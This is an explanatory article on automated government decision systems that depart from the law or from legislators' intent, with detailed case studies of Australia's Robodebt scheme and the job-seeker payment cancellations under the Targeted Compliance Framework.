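# When automated government rulings conflict with democratic decisions

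## What an automated ruling is and when it conflicts with a democratic decision

An automated ruling is a decision about a person's rights, duties or money that a computer system makes, or effectively determines even though an official signs it. Governments issue such rulings when they award benefits, demand repayments, fine drivers and screen air passengers. A democratic decision is one that voters make themselves or through the people they elect, such as a referendum result, a statute or a budget vote. Most automated rulings exist to carry out a democratic decision. The two conflict when the rulings systematically depart from the decision that governs them.

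Governments were automating rulings long before the current interest in artificial intelligence. By 1963 the US Internal Revenue Service had a computer that compared tax returns with a master file and wrote notices to taxpayers, according to David Freeman Engstrom's *The Automated State* (2024). By 2008 every American state had automated a significant part of its benefits administration, according to Danielle Keats Citron's *Technological Due Process*. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards's *The Inscrutable Code?* (2025) counts at least fifty-five automated systems that government in Britain has used.

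### The systems and the officials around them

How much the computer does varies between offices. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards distinguish six roles. Software may set out options for an official to choose from, recommend a single outcome, or carry out an outcome unless an official stops it. It may also pass a case to a human, replace a decision a human has already reached, or handle the whole case alone. The legal form of a ruling is a poor guide to the software's role, because a ruling is no less automated when an official merely signs off on it. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials in the Dutch student-grants office of the early 1980s were formally responsible for every application but in practice pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed.

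An official who can replace the system's ruling with another has a power of override. This differs from discretion, which is a legal power to weigh the circumstances of the individual case. An official can have discretion on paper but no way to use it in the software, though some software does allow it. Citron describes a Florida benefits system in which a caseworker interviewed the claimant by telephone, judged whether hardship justified paying cash assistance beyond the usual time limit, and typed in the answer.

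Human review and appeal are two further safeguards that come up often. In human review, an official inside the agency checks the ruling before or after it takes effect. An appeal goes to a tribunal or another body that can change the ruling. Dutch law requires agencies to hear a citizen's objection first, and the citizen can then go to an administrative court without a lawyer.

The technology matters because it affects how easily people can find a mistake. In a rule-based system, programmers write the policy's conditions into decision tables, and a "rules engine" applies the tables to the facts of each claim. A learned model takes its criteria from patterns in past data, as when a tax authority predicts from earlier cases which returns deserve an audit. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a learned model that takes and produces text. A patient reviewer can find the faulty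 line in a decision table, but a learned model may have no such line. Ho, a law professor at Stanford, mentions a state agency that claimed its system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules, which, if true, would mean that nobody had written those rules into the system.

Most of the scandals so far have involved the simpler technology. Engstrom points out that many of the American benefits failures came from hard-coded if-then statements that someone who can't program could print out and follow.

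### One claim, from the vote to the claimant

A hypothetical thirty-year-old man in Colorado in 2005 has no children, has lost his job and applies for food stamps, the federal help with groceries that the states administer. Under the Food Stamp Act and its regulations, an unemployed adult without children gets three months of help, with six exceptions that refer to other exceptions, which refer to still others. In this example, one of the exceptions covers him and entitles him to a fourth month.

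The first departures from what legislators intended can arise in the text Congress passed. Legislators may agree on an aim but pass wording that is vague, or that contradicts itself once someone follows all the cross-references. Everyone who later implements the law works from that wording.

Much of the detail then comes from delegated rules, which are regulations that ministers or agencies make under a power the legislature gave them. The US Supreme Court requires only that Congress supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and that principle can be very loose. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, must police "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". An agency can therefore write a rule that few legislators would have voted for. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) explains that procedure offsets this freedom. Agencies generally have to invite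 public comment on a proposed rule and give detailed reasons for it, and courts can review the result.

The specification comes after the rules and lists what the software has to do. At this stage, policy staff and system designers decide what vague terms mean and which exceptions get their own field. The technology can also shape the policy before anyone has written code. Citron cites a legal-aid worker in Massachusetts who recalled that computer specialists had talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

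Programmers then translate the specification into code. They seldom know benefits law, and they like questions with a yes or no answer. Citron's example is the food-stamp limit, which a programmer might be tempted to shorten to a flat three months without its exceptions. If that happened, the Colorado man and everyone like him would lose their fourth month. Colorado launched a new benefits system in September 2004, and by April 2007 programmers had put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into it.

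An automated ruling also depends on facts about the person, many of which come from other agencies. Data-matching software estimates how likely it is that two sets of personal details belong to the same person, so someone may be credited with the wages of another person who has the same name. A federal service that traces parents who owe child support has wrongly identified people in this way, and some of them didn't find out until the state took money from their pay. Sharing data can also change how the law works in practice, even when the data is accurate. Bovens and Zouridis observe that when a student-grants office links its computers to those of the tax authority, it is more efficient for both systems to use one definition of income. That is a political choice because it changes who gets a grant, although it looks like a technical one.

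The output is an eligibility finding and a sum of money. Colorado's system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so a claimant who received the wrong answer could not readily tell whether the computer had applied a bad rule or used a bad fact.

In Colorado, a caseworker reviewed the result before it became final. Such a review can fail because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Colorado caseworkers did notice errors, and they entered fictitious data into the system to get around the faulty rules. A claimant might then receive the right payment based on a file containing false information.

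Finally, claimants have to be able to get into the system. For two years, Colorado's website sent people who needed emergency help to a telephone line with nine options, none of them for food stamps or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. In 2005, Florida's online application was the only way to apply, and it had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law entitled such relatives to help. The missing option was in effect a ruling against them that caseworkers could not override, and the state agreed to add the option only when it settled a lawsuit.

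### Three kinds of conflict

The clearest conflict is a ruling that contradicts the text of a law. Colorado's system denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were in neither federal nor state law. It cut off food stamps to people with past drug problems, which violated a Colorado statute. It also wrongly gave food stamps to college students who did not work the twenty hours a week that federal law required. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by a method the statute did not allow. A court can settle such a case by comparing the ruling with the law.

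A ruling can also fit the text of a law but defeat the law's purpose. Under the old Dutch traffic law, a prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing. Since 1990, cameras and computers have issued fixed fines under a new statute, which Bovens and Zouridis report permits no such reduction. If the purpose was to make drivers obey posted limits, fining a driver when the sign was missing does little to serve it. If the purpose was cheap and uniform enforcement, the system does what the legislature wanted. Such a conflict is harder to establish than a breach of the text because people can honestly disagree about a statute's purpose.

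A less debatable example is Arkansas, which in 2016 replaced nurses' home visits to disabled residents with an algorithm that set their hours of care. Calo and Citron report that the algorithm reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". The description was literally true, but it defeated the point of assessing what care he needed. The state's highest court also found that the agency had probably failed to give proper notice of the change.

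Finally, voters or legislators can reject the result of a ruling even when the ruling is lawful. A legislature may authorise a scoring system and repeal it after seeing what it does, or voters may repeal it in a referendum. Something close to this happened with Britain's school-leaving grades in 2020, when a formula marked many pupils down and the government restored the grades within days of the uproar. But protest is weaker evidence than a vote, because it shows how strongly those who lost feel and little about what the majority thinks.

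A stray error belongs to none of these. An official who mistypes one man's wages has not put the agency in conflict with the legislature. The test is whether the same thing would happen to everyone in the same position. Citron reports that about 2.93% of Colorado's food-stamp decisions were wrong before its new system went live, and 7.42% a year later, when the national rate was 5.48%. The higher rate proves little by itself, since new software brings confusion and typing errors. Colorado is a case of conflict because its decision tables contained faulty rules, each of which repeated the same departure from the law in every claim that met its conditions.

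A constitutional court also overrules a majority when it strikes down a statute to protect somebody's rights, but in a constitutional democracy it does so legitimately. The constitution gives it that power, the judges hear both sides and publish their reasons, and the people can respond by amending the constitution. Critics of judicial review think judges use the power too freely, but its holder and limits are public. Nobody has given a decision table authority to set a statute aside. Once a court has struck down a provision, however, an automated ruling that does not apply it complies with the law.

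### The debate over automated administration

Bovens and Zouridis start from the "street-level bureaucrat", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for an official who deals with citizens directly and has substantial discretion over what they get. The Dutch student-grants office once employed many such officials. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

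The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, and each step it automated forced it to standardise the step before. After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis welcome much of this because the prejudices of individual officials no longer matter. They also cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where an expert system fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily.

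Discretion had moved to the system designers, legal staff and computer experts who choose the definitions and draw the decision trees. In the Dutch case they turned the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, and the administrative court rejected their interpretation. Bovens and Zouridis ask to whom such people are accountable. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. A superior countersigned the old grants officer's decisions, and a court could review how he had used his discretion. A designer who sets a definition for every student in the country may answer to nobody in particular, and people disagree about who should then take the blame.

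Their other worry is that a system that never departs from its rules can be arbitrary, because it takes no account of facts its designers did not foresee. They propose hardship clauses, which let an agency depart from a rule when the result would be patently unjust. They also propose public access to the decision trees and parliamentary checks on how designers have translated statutes. Their evidence comes from two Dutch agencies, and they confine the argument to large offices that process thousands of cases under detailed law. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later extended the argument to organisations that use data science.

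Citron drew a more pessimistic conclusion from American law. She argued that software makes general rules and decides individual cases at the same time, without the safeguards the law has long relied on for each. An agency that makes a general rule has to let the public take part, and an agency that decides a person's case has to give that person notice and a chance to be heard. When a programmer alters a rule while translating it into code, the agency has in effect made new policy for thousands of people without public comment. A person who loses a benefit gets a notice that does not explain why, and perhaps a hearing before an officer who assumes that computers are right.

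Another weakness of the hearing is that American courts decide how much procedure the state owes a claimant with a cost-benefit test, from the 1976 Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*, that can leave out the benefits to other people. In an invented example, an expert would charge $50,000 to examine the software and the claimant stands to regain $2,000, so the test weighs against paying for the expert. If the same faulty rule has cost a thousand people $2,000 each, one examination protects $2 million, but a test applied to a single hearing leaves out the other 999 people. Citron's point is that the examination has a high fixed cost, while its benefits accumulate over many cases.

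Thirteen years later, Calo and Citron extended the argument to why agencies exist. The US Constitution vests all legislative power in Congress, and the courts let Congress delegate some of it to agencies because agencies can build up expertise, respond to events and adapt policy to individual cases. An agency that hands its decisions to software it does not understand gives up those abilities. Calo and Citron asked why a Congress that likes automation should not hire the software company directly. Their main example was Arkansas, where officials admitted in federal court that they did not know how the care algorithm worked and that in many instances they lacked the expertise to detect its errors.

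The argument is strong against an agency like that one. It is weaker as a description of government in general, because lawsuits draw attention to failures and not to systems that run well. Calo and Citron also concede that most of their examples come from state agencies, while the theory of delegation they rely on was developed for federal ones. They still want agencies to adopt the technology where it makes them more expert and responsive.

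Cary Coglianese and David Lehr had already defended some of these tools. A learned model needs an "objective function", a mathematical statement of its goal, and they inferred that an agency using such a model will always have the intelligible principle that the Supreme Court requires. They added that delegating to an algorithm differs from delegating to a private company because an algorithm has no interests. Calo and Citron replied that this confuses the legal test with the reasons behind it. They have a point, because an agency can state a goal precisely and still choose the wrong one, for instance by telling a model to minimise payments under a statute meant to provide care. But a written goal is easier to challenge than the unspoken habits of many officials.

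Engstrom compares automated rulings with those of human officials. Among the adjudicators who decide disability claims for the US Social Security Administration, some grant benefits 10% of the time and others 90%. They all apply the same statute, so unless their caseloads differ enormously, some of them are departing far from what Congress enacted. The agency has since built software that catches errors in draft decisions. Engstrom also denies that the law ever required full transparency from government, and he warns that heavy new procedures can keep already timid agencies from acting. He would rather courts and officials adapt existing administrative law to the new tools.

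The figures on disability claims suggest that officials, like machines, depart from democratic decisions, but the two kinds of departure differ. An applicant who draws a harsh adjudicator might have fared better with another, whereas a wrong rule in a decision table applies to every applicant it covers. Engstrom accepts much of this. He writes that individual challenges to benefits decisions do little to fix systemic problems, and that law has always had difficulty making agencies think critically about the design of their systems before harm occurs. He disagrees with Citron largely about whether existing law can be adapted to do that.

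## Robodebt: a debt rule that the statute did not allow

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government ran between 2015 and 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. It calculated people's debts from their average income over a long period, often a whole year, although the law set their benefits by what they earned in each fortnight. Hundreds of thousands of people received demands for money that the government had no legal basis to claim. Some of them took their cases to a tribunal and won, but the government kept using the same method against everyone else.

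The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes that heard 115 witnesses. The Tasmanian Times, a local news site, reprinted the overview of her findings as *Report* (2023).

### From a year's wages to a debt

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit for a fortnight depended on their actual income in that fortnight. The aim was to support people when they needed it, so a casual worker with no shifts in March could get help that month even after earning well in January.

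The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had for years compared the income recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. It treated a gap as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income, but only in limited circumstances, and often the recipient agreed that the average was right.

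Under Robodebt, the department sent the recipient the employer's figure and asked for an explanation online. If the person did not reply, could not explain the gap, or confirmed the employer's figure, the computer spread the income evenly over the period the employer had reported. That period was often the entire financial year, even if the person had worked for only part of it. Wherever the average was higher than the amount a recipient could earn before losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment. The department could add a 10% penalty, deduct the money from current benefits, take the person's tax refund or call in debt collectors.

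In a hypothetical example with simplified benefit rates, a worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the computer spreads it over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each.

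| Each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What the system assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | 13 × A$450 = A$5,850 |

She owes nothing, and the department demands A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty.

Suppose another worker earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed the benefit for 13 fortnights and declared no income. His employer would also report A$26,000, and he really would owe A$5,850. The annual figure is the same for both workers, so it cannot show which one was overpaid. In the old reviews, officers could tell the two apart because they asked for the pay records.

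Averaging does no harm to people whose pay never changes, but it misstates the fortnightly income of people who move in and out of work. A fortnightly test helps these people most.

### What ministers and Parliament heard

In June 2014, Human Services set out the scheme's essential features in an internal minute that did not mention legislation as an obstacle, according to *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales. In October, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, heard of the idea and consulted its own lawyers. They pointed out that the Act required actual fortnightly income and were concerned that averaging might not be consistent with it. The department's policy staff wrote more bluntly that averaging did not accord with the legislation and could produce the wrong debt.

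LSJ reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that Social Services passed the legal advice to Human Services at the time. But Human Services knew the substance of it, because the brief it sent to two ministers in February 2015 included Social Services' warning that the scheme would need a change in the law. One of the ministers, Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the brief on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should work on the necessary changes to policy and legislation.

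Within two weeks, by 3 March, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that omitted the warning and stated that the scheme needed no legislation. The draft did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the government would assess income and calculate payments as before. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March as part of a package, which was one of 51 social services proposals for that year's budget.

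The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed averaging had been dropped in the meantime. The proposal still provided for 866,857 reviews, and the expected savings from them had fallen only slightly, from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion.

Parliament never got the chance to decide whether averaging should be lawful. In the May 2015 budget, the government presented the package as a way to prevent fraud and recover debts, and expected it to save A$1.7 billion over five years. A bill to permit averaging would have had to change the terms of benefits that people had received years earlier. The Royal Commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition in Parliament and from the public.

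The governing coalition's election manifesto and Cabinet's approval, which a defender of the scheme could cite as a democratic mandate, did not change the law. The manifesto listed budget control and debt reduction as the second priority, but a manifesto does not amend an Act. The elected ministers in Cabinet approved a description of the plan that left out the unlawful part. The Royal Commission later recommended that any such proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include the legal advice on that question.

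Criticism grew once the online system was fully running in September 2016 and the department was sending 20,000 letters a week. Newspapers reported plainly wrong debts and people who first heard about their debt from a debt collector. In December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, told the Minister for Human Services in a letter that averaging was producing inaccurate debts.

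The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry early in 2017. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the government could use averages "as a last resort" but cited no statute or court ruling. The department gave the Ombudsman that opinion but withheld the one from 2014. When he pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed it over and said Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct the figures. That was untrue, because the plan had let recipients do this from the start.

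In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. That conclusion rested on misleading information from the department. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was legal, including to counter a Senate committee's adverse findings.

### Why tribunal losses did not stop the scheme

A recipient could challenge a debt before the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set it aside, but few did. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, which recipients needed to understand to find the error. Terry Carney, a law professor and former member of the tribunal, writes in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023) that tribunals corrected only 0.05% of robodebts.

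Some of those who appealed won on the central point. Tribunal members held that an income average could not by itself prove what a person had earned, and so could not prove a debt.

The law required the head of Social Services to give due regard to relevant tribunal decisions when applying government policy. If Human Services thought a decision contained a significant legal error, it was supposed to refer the case to Social Services, which could appeal to the tribunal's second tier. The Royal Commission found that Human Services neither referred the cases nor changed its method. It did what the tribunal ordered for each person who had appealed, usually by gathering other evidence and recalculating the debt, but kept averaging everyone else's income.

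The tribunal's first tier did not publish its decisions, which made them easier to ignore. A person with the same kind of debt had no easy way to find out that the tribunal had already rejected the method.

The department's incentives help explain why it accepted defeats instead of appealing. If the hypothetical worker above had won her case, the department would have lost A$5,850. If it had appealed and lost again, the higher-level ruling would have put the whole scheme at risk, because the department was using the same method to raise hundreds of thousands of debts. Carney writes that the government "gamed" the system of review.

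Some of the failure may have been plain neglect. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, told the inquiry she had never read a 2017 decision in which the tribunal found that the debts were not legally enforceable. But neglect cannot explain the response to later legal advice. In mid-2018 Human Services referred a decision to Social Services, which asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In a draft delivered that August, the firm advised that the government could not determine a person's entitlement by averaging tax-office income. Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it, and the averaging continued for another fifteen months.

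A successful appeal therefore helped the person who brought it but did not change the rule. The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier social security decisions with significant legal conclusions, and that both departments alert their most senior officials to important ones.

### Amato and the class action

Two welfare recipients, Masterton and Amato, went to the Federal Court in 2019. In March, government lawyers advised Human Services that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt, because her income had varied and no statute allowed the department to treat it as constant. The department recalculated her debt to zero from other evidence, hoping to end the case, when it could have argued the point and obtained a ruling. It had handled its losses at the tribunal the same way.

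It did, however, agree to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. He advised in September 2019 that an average could not show a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over the dates the employer had reported. The government then settled with Amato. As part of the settlement, the Federal Court declared in November that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The government had stopped defending the method by then, so the declaration was not a defeat at trial, though it is sometimes described as one.

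On 19 November 2019, shortly before that settlement became final, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averages. A class action began the same day. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on unjust enrichment, one of the class action's main claims, and the government promised to refund what people had paid and cancel the unpaid debts.

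According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but the averages could not show who they were or what they owed. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry found the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

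Under the first settlement, the government agreed to pay a further A$112 million, including legal costs, as interest on the money it had wrongly held. It also consented to declarations that some of its decisions were invalid, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021 and called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration".

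After the Royal Commission uncovered evidence of what officials had known, the claimants went back to court alleging misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that officials commit when they harm people by exceeding their powers knowingly or with reckless indifference. The government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, and Beach (2026) approved the settlement on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The summary at the head of his judgment describes a "fiasco in public administration". Because the parties settled, the misfeasance claim did not go to trial.

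About 125,000 registered claimants will share the A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Costs could bring the settlement to A$548.5 million. In September 2026 the government was preparing a bill to exempt the payments from tax and from income tests, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without an exemption, the compensation could count as income.

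SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so most of it appears to be money the government should never have demanded. The scheme's running costs, including staff hired to answer enquiries, would be additional.

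### Findings against individuals

Holmes put her referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter and sent six names to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that the Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate in June 2024, arguing that the Royal Commission had already fully explored the conduct and that the Anti-Corruption Commission could not itself impose a sanction. It later reversed that decision and began an investigation in April 2025.

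The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, a former head of Human Services.

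Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result. The commission made its findings on the balance of probabilities, but concluded that the admissible evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions it obtained cannot be used in a criminal trial.

Critics also objected to the private hearings. An opinion piece, Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, argues that the law allowed the commission to hear the witnesses in public. The commission replied in its report that public hearings require exceptional circumstances and that these referrals did not meet that threshold. The findings came eleven years after Cabinet approved the scheme.

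### What automation added

Many people who have studied Robodebt see it as a human failure. Ng (2025), in *Technology and Public Law*, traces it and similar disasters to deliberate choices by politicians and civil servants. Carney writes that automation itself was not the issue, and notes that earlier computer systems had protected welfare recipients from some of the worst errors when the government cut staff.

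Robodebt's arithmetic was simple division. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff relied on tax figures to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond. The unlawful rule was therefore in use before the online system existed, and having an official handle the case did not make it lawful.

At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, officers would have needed 43 years to get through the 866,857 cases in the original plan. With the online system, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. By 27 January 2017, about four months after the full launch, 99,404 people had debts based on averages, 76% of everyone who had gone through the online process. A tribunal that hears one appeal at a time could not keep up, especially when the department treated each tribunal decision as applying only to the person who appealed.

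The shift in the burden of proof to recipients is harder to attribute. Officials could have made this change without automation, and they did so in the manual version. But the projected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, and checking pay records with employers takes staff time. The Royal Commission found that officials deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. When a recipient did not reply, the system raised a debt without anyone asking why.

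Many recipients did not respond, and officials had reason to expect this because only about 40% had got in touch during the 2015 pilots. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. Those who did respond might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their former employers had gone out of business.

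The software also had unintended faults. It sometimes deleted income that a recipient had already declared, and it counted the same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Better testing could have fixed these faults, but even without them the worker in the example would still have received a demand for A$5,850.

The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries. This put people back into the process, but the department kept the averaging rule until November 2019.

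## Australia's job-seeker penalties: the law changed and the system did not

The Targeted Compliance Framework is the set of rules and software that Australia uses to penalise unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to look for work. Unlike Robodebt, which never had a legal basis, automatic cancellation of payments under this framework was lawful until April 2022, when Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the governing statute. Officials then had to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically until July 2024.

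The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) investigates how two agencies left the job-seeker penalty system unchanged after the law changed. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy and runs the software. Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, pays the benefits and decides on the heavier penalties.

### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

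People on unemployment benefits have to agree to a job plan, apply for jobs and attend appointments. An outside contractor usually sets these tasks and gives a demerit to anyone who misses one without a valid reason. After three demerits, the contractor interviews the person to check that the tasks are suitable. After five, Services Australia does its own check, and people it considers capable of the tasks enter the "Penalty Zone". A first failure there costs a week's payment and a second costs two weeks'. After a third, the person loses the payment entirely, has to reapply and gets nothing for four weeks. At 2025 rates, a job seeker with a partner would lose about A$1,430 over those four weeks.

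In the Penalty Zone, an official at Services Australia decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse for each failure. If the official rejected the excuse for a third failure and recorded the failure, the computer immediately cancelled the payment. Before April 2022, this followed the statute, which required cancellation once the official had rejected the excuse.

Under the amendment, the official also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response for the particular person. The memorandum that accompanied the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day. Even if that person had no excuse for missing the morning appointment, the official could now decide not to cancel the payment.

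Nobody changed the software to allow for this, and the Ombudsman found that officials never considered the second question either. A person took part in every case, but only in the part of the decision that the amendment had not changed. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were contrary to law. His conclusion is an opinion, not a court judgment, but neither agency rejected his recommendations.

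The error affected 964 people, or about 36 a month. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* gives the figure as 9,642, apparently because the Ombudsman's overview prints 964 with the footnote mark 2 directly after it. The Ombudsman's timeline gives 964. Information Age reports 1,009, which includes 45 people who lost their payments after the July 2024 pause. Their payments were cancelled under a different section of the Act, which covers people who fail to get back in touch within four weeks, and DEWR did not pause cancellations under that section until September.

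### What Parliament had asked for

DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had intended the amendment to match existing practice, so it had planned no changes to its processes. Services Australia already restored a payment immediately if it accepted an excuse shortly after cancelling it, and the looser wording would support that practice. The memorandum also reflected this intention.

This gives the agencies a partial defence, since a member of Parliament who read the memorandum could have voted for the bill expecting nothing to change. But the memorandum also described a power to spare people whenever a penalty was "not the appropriate response", and the enacted text, on which the Ombudsman relied, put no limit on that power.

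Parliament was also plainly uneasy about automation. The same Act required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework, binding rules on fairness, privacy, transparency and human rights for job seekers who use digital services. By August 2025 she had still not issued it. DEWR said that after the Royal Commission on Robodebt she had waited for a government-wide policy on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that she could have issued the rules and revised them later, and that she had already been legally required to issue them for more than a year when the Royal Commission reported.

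DEWR's policy staff assumed that the department's lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording would do. Neither team checked with the other. The lawyers later told the Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

Services Australia came closest to catching the problem. When it saw a draft of the bill in April 2021, it asked DEWR about the removal of "must" and said a meeting to discuss its questions was "critically important". After they met, DEWR wrote that the bill would support existing processes and that it understood Services Australia had found no effects on Services Australia's own work. The Ombudsman saw no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again, and the agency could produce no record of how it had satisfied itself on those questions.

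### Why the checks missed it

DEWR's staff did find other faults in the software. In April 2020 they found that it was keeping people in the Penalty Zone too long, and in June 2021 they found a second error with the same effect. Together the two errors affected 1,165 people. In February 2024 a regular check showed that the repairs had caused a third error, which had wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people.

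Testers could catch such errors by checking the software against the department's business rules, the written requirements programmers work from. But nobody had updated those rules after the amendment, so automatic cancellation passed the check. The Ombudsman could not establish that DEWR's tests ever compared the software with the Act itself.

Services Australia had a check meant to find decisions that legislation did not support. It would probably have missed these cancellations too, because the agency believed that legislation supported them. A team investigated serious harm to individual customers, but it looked for signs of poor administration, and a cancellation that followed the normal process would have shown none.

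Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July. It made no public announcement at the time and did not brief the Ombudsman's office until late November.

The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. He was sure it should have stopped in March 2024, when the draft advice made the risk much more certain. He wrote that DEWR appeared to have passed the risk on to job seekers. If DEWR had paused and the lawyers had turned out to be wrong, it would have lost a few months of penalties, whereas by continuing it risked unlawfully taking four weeks' income from people who were already poor.

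### The Deloitte review and what followed

DEWR commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to examine the software. Deloitte reported in June 2025 that the system had become increasingly unstable, which made flawed rulings more likely. Old design flaws had harmed some job seekers, and the unforeseen effects of later changes had harmed others. Deloitte also found that the system's logic did not match the law or the policy behind it, and could not give an assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

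The review did not cover Services Australia's systems or the decisions of human officials, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). Region reports that the version DEWR posted in October 2025 removed more than a dozen errors, and DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) notes further corrections in February 2026. The finding that the cancellations were unlawful does not depend on the review, because DEWR's outside lawyers had raised the problem more than a year before Deloitte began work on it.

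DEWR accepted all seven of the Ombudsman's recommendations, and Services Australia accepted the five that concerned it. They agreed to train staff every year in how to exercise discretion, decide who checks new bills against existing software, and prepare a plan for correcting errors that affect many people. DEWR also agreed to issue the overdue Digital Protections Framework and not to resume the cancellations until they complied with the law. It conceded that neither the original 2018 system nor the 2022 changes had sufficiently translated the legislation into decisions and software.

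In March 2025 DEWR also paused the one-week and two-week penalties, as well as cancellations for people who refuse or lose a job. By August it was reviewing each unlawful cancellation and had begun to arrange compensation. It had separately repaid more than A$1.2 million because of programming errors, according to InnovationAus' *Senate demands release of welfare tech probe*. The Ombudsman published a second report in December, and DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepts the recommendations that concern the department.

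The rest of the framework stayed in operation after the first report. Every quarter, thousands of people still had their payments suspended, according to the charity Brotherhood of St Laurence in its statement *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings*. The Australian Council of Social Service called on the government to stop using the whole framework immediately in *Damaging compliance system must stop immediately after damning Ombudsman report* (2025).

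### How a learned model can apply the old law

A model trained on past decisions can have the same fault, because officials may have made those decisions under a law that no longer applies.

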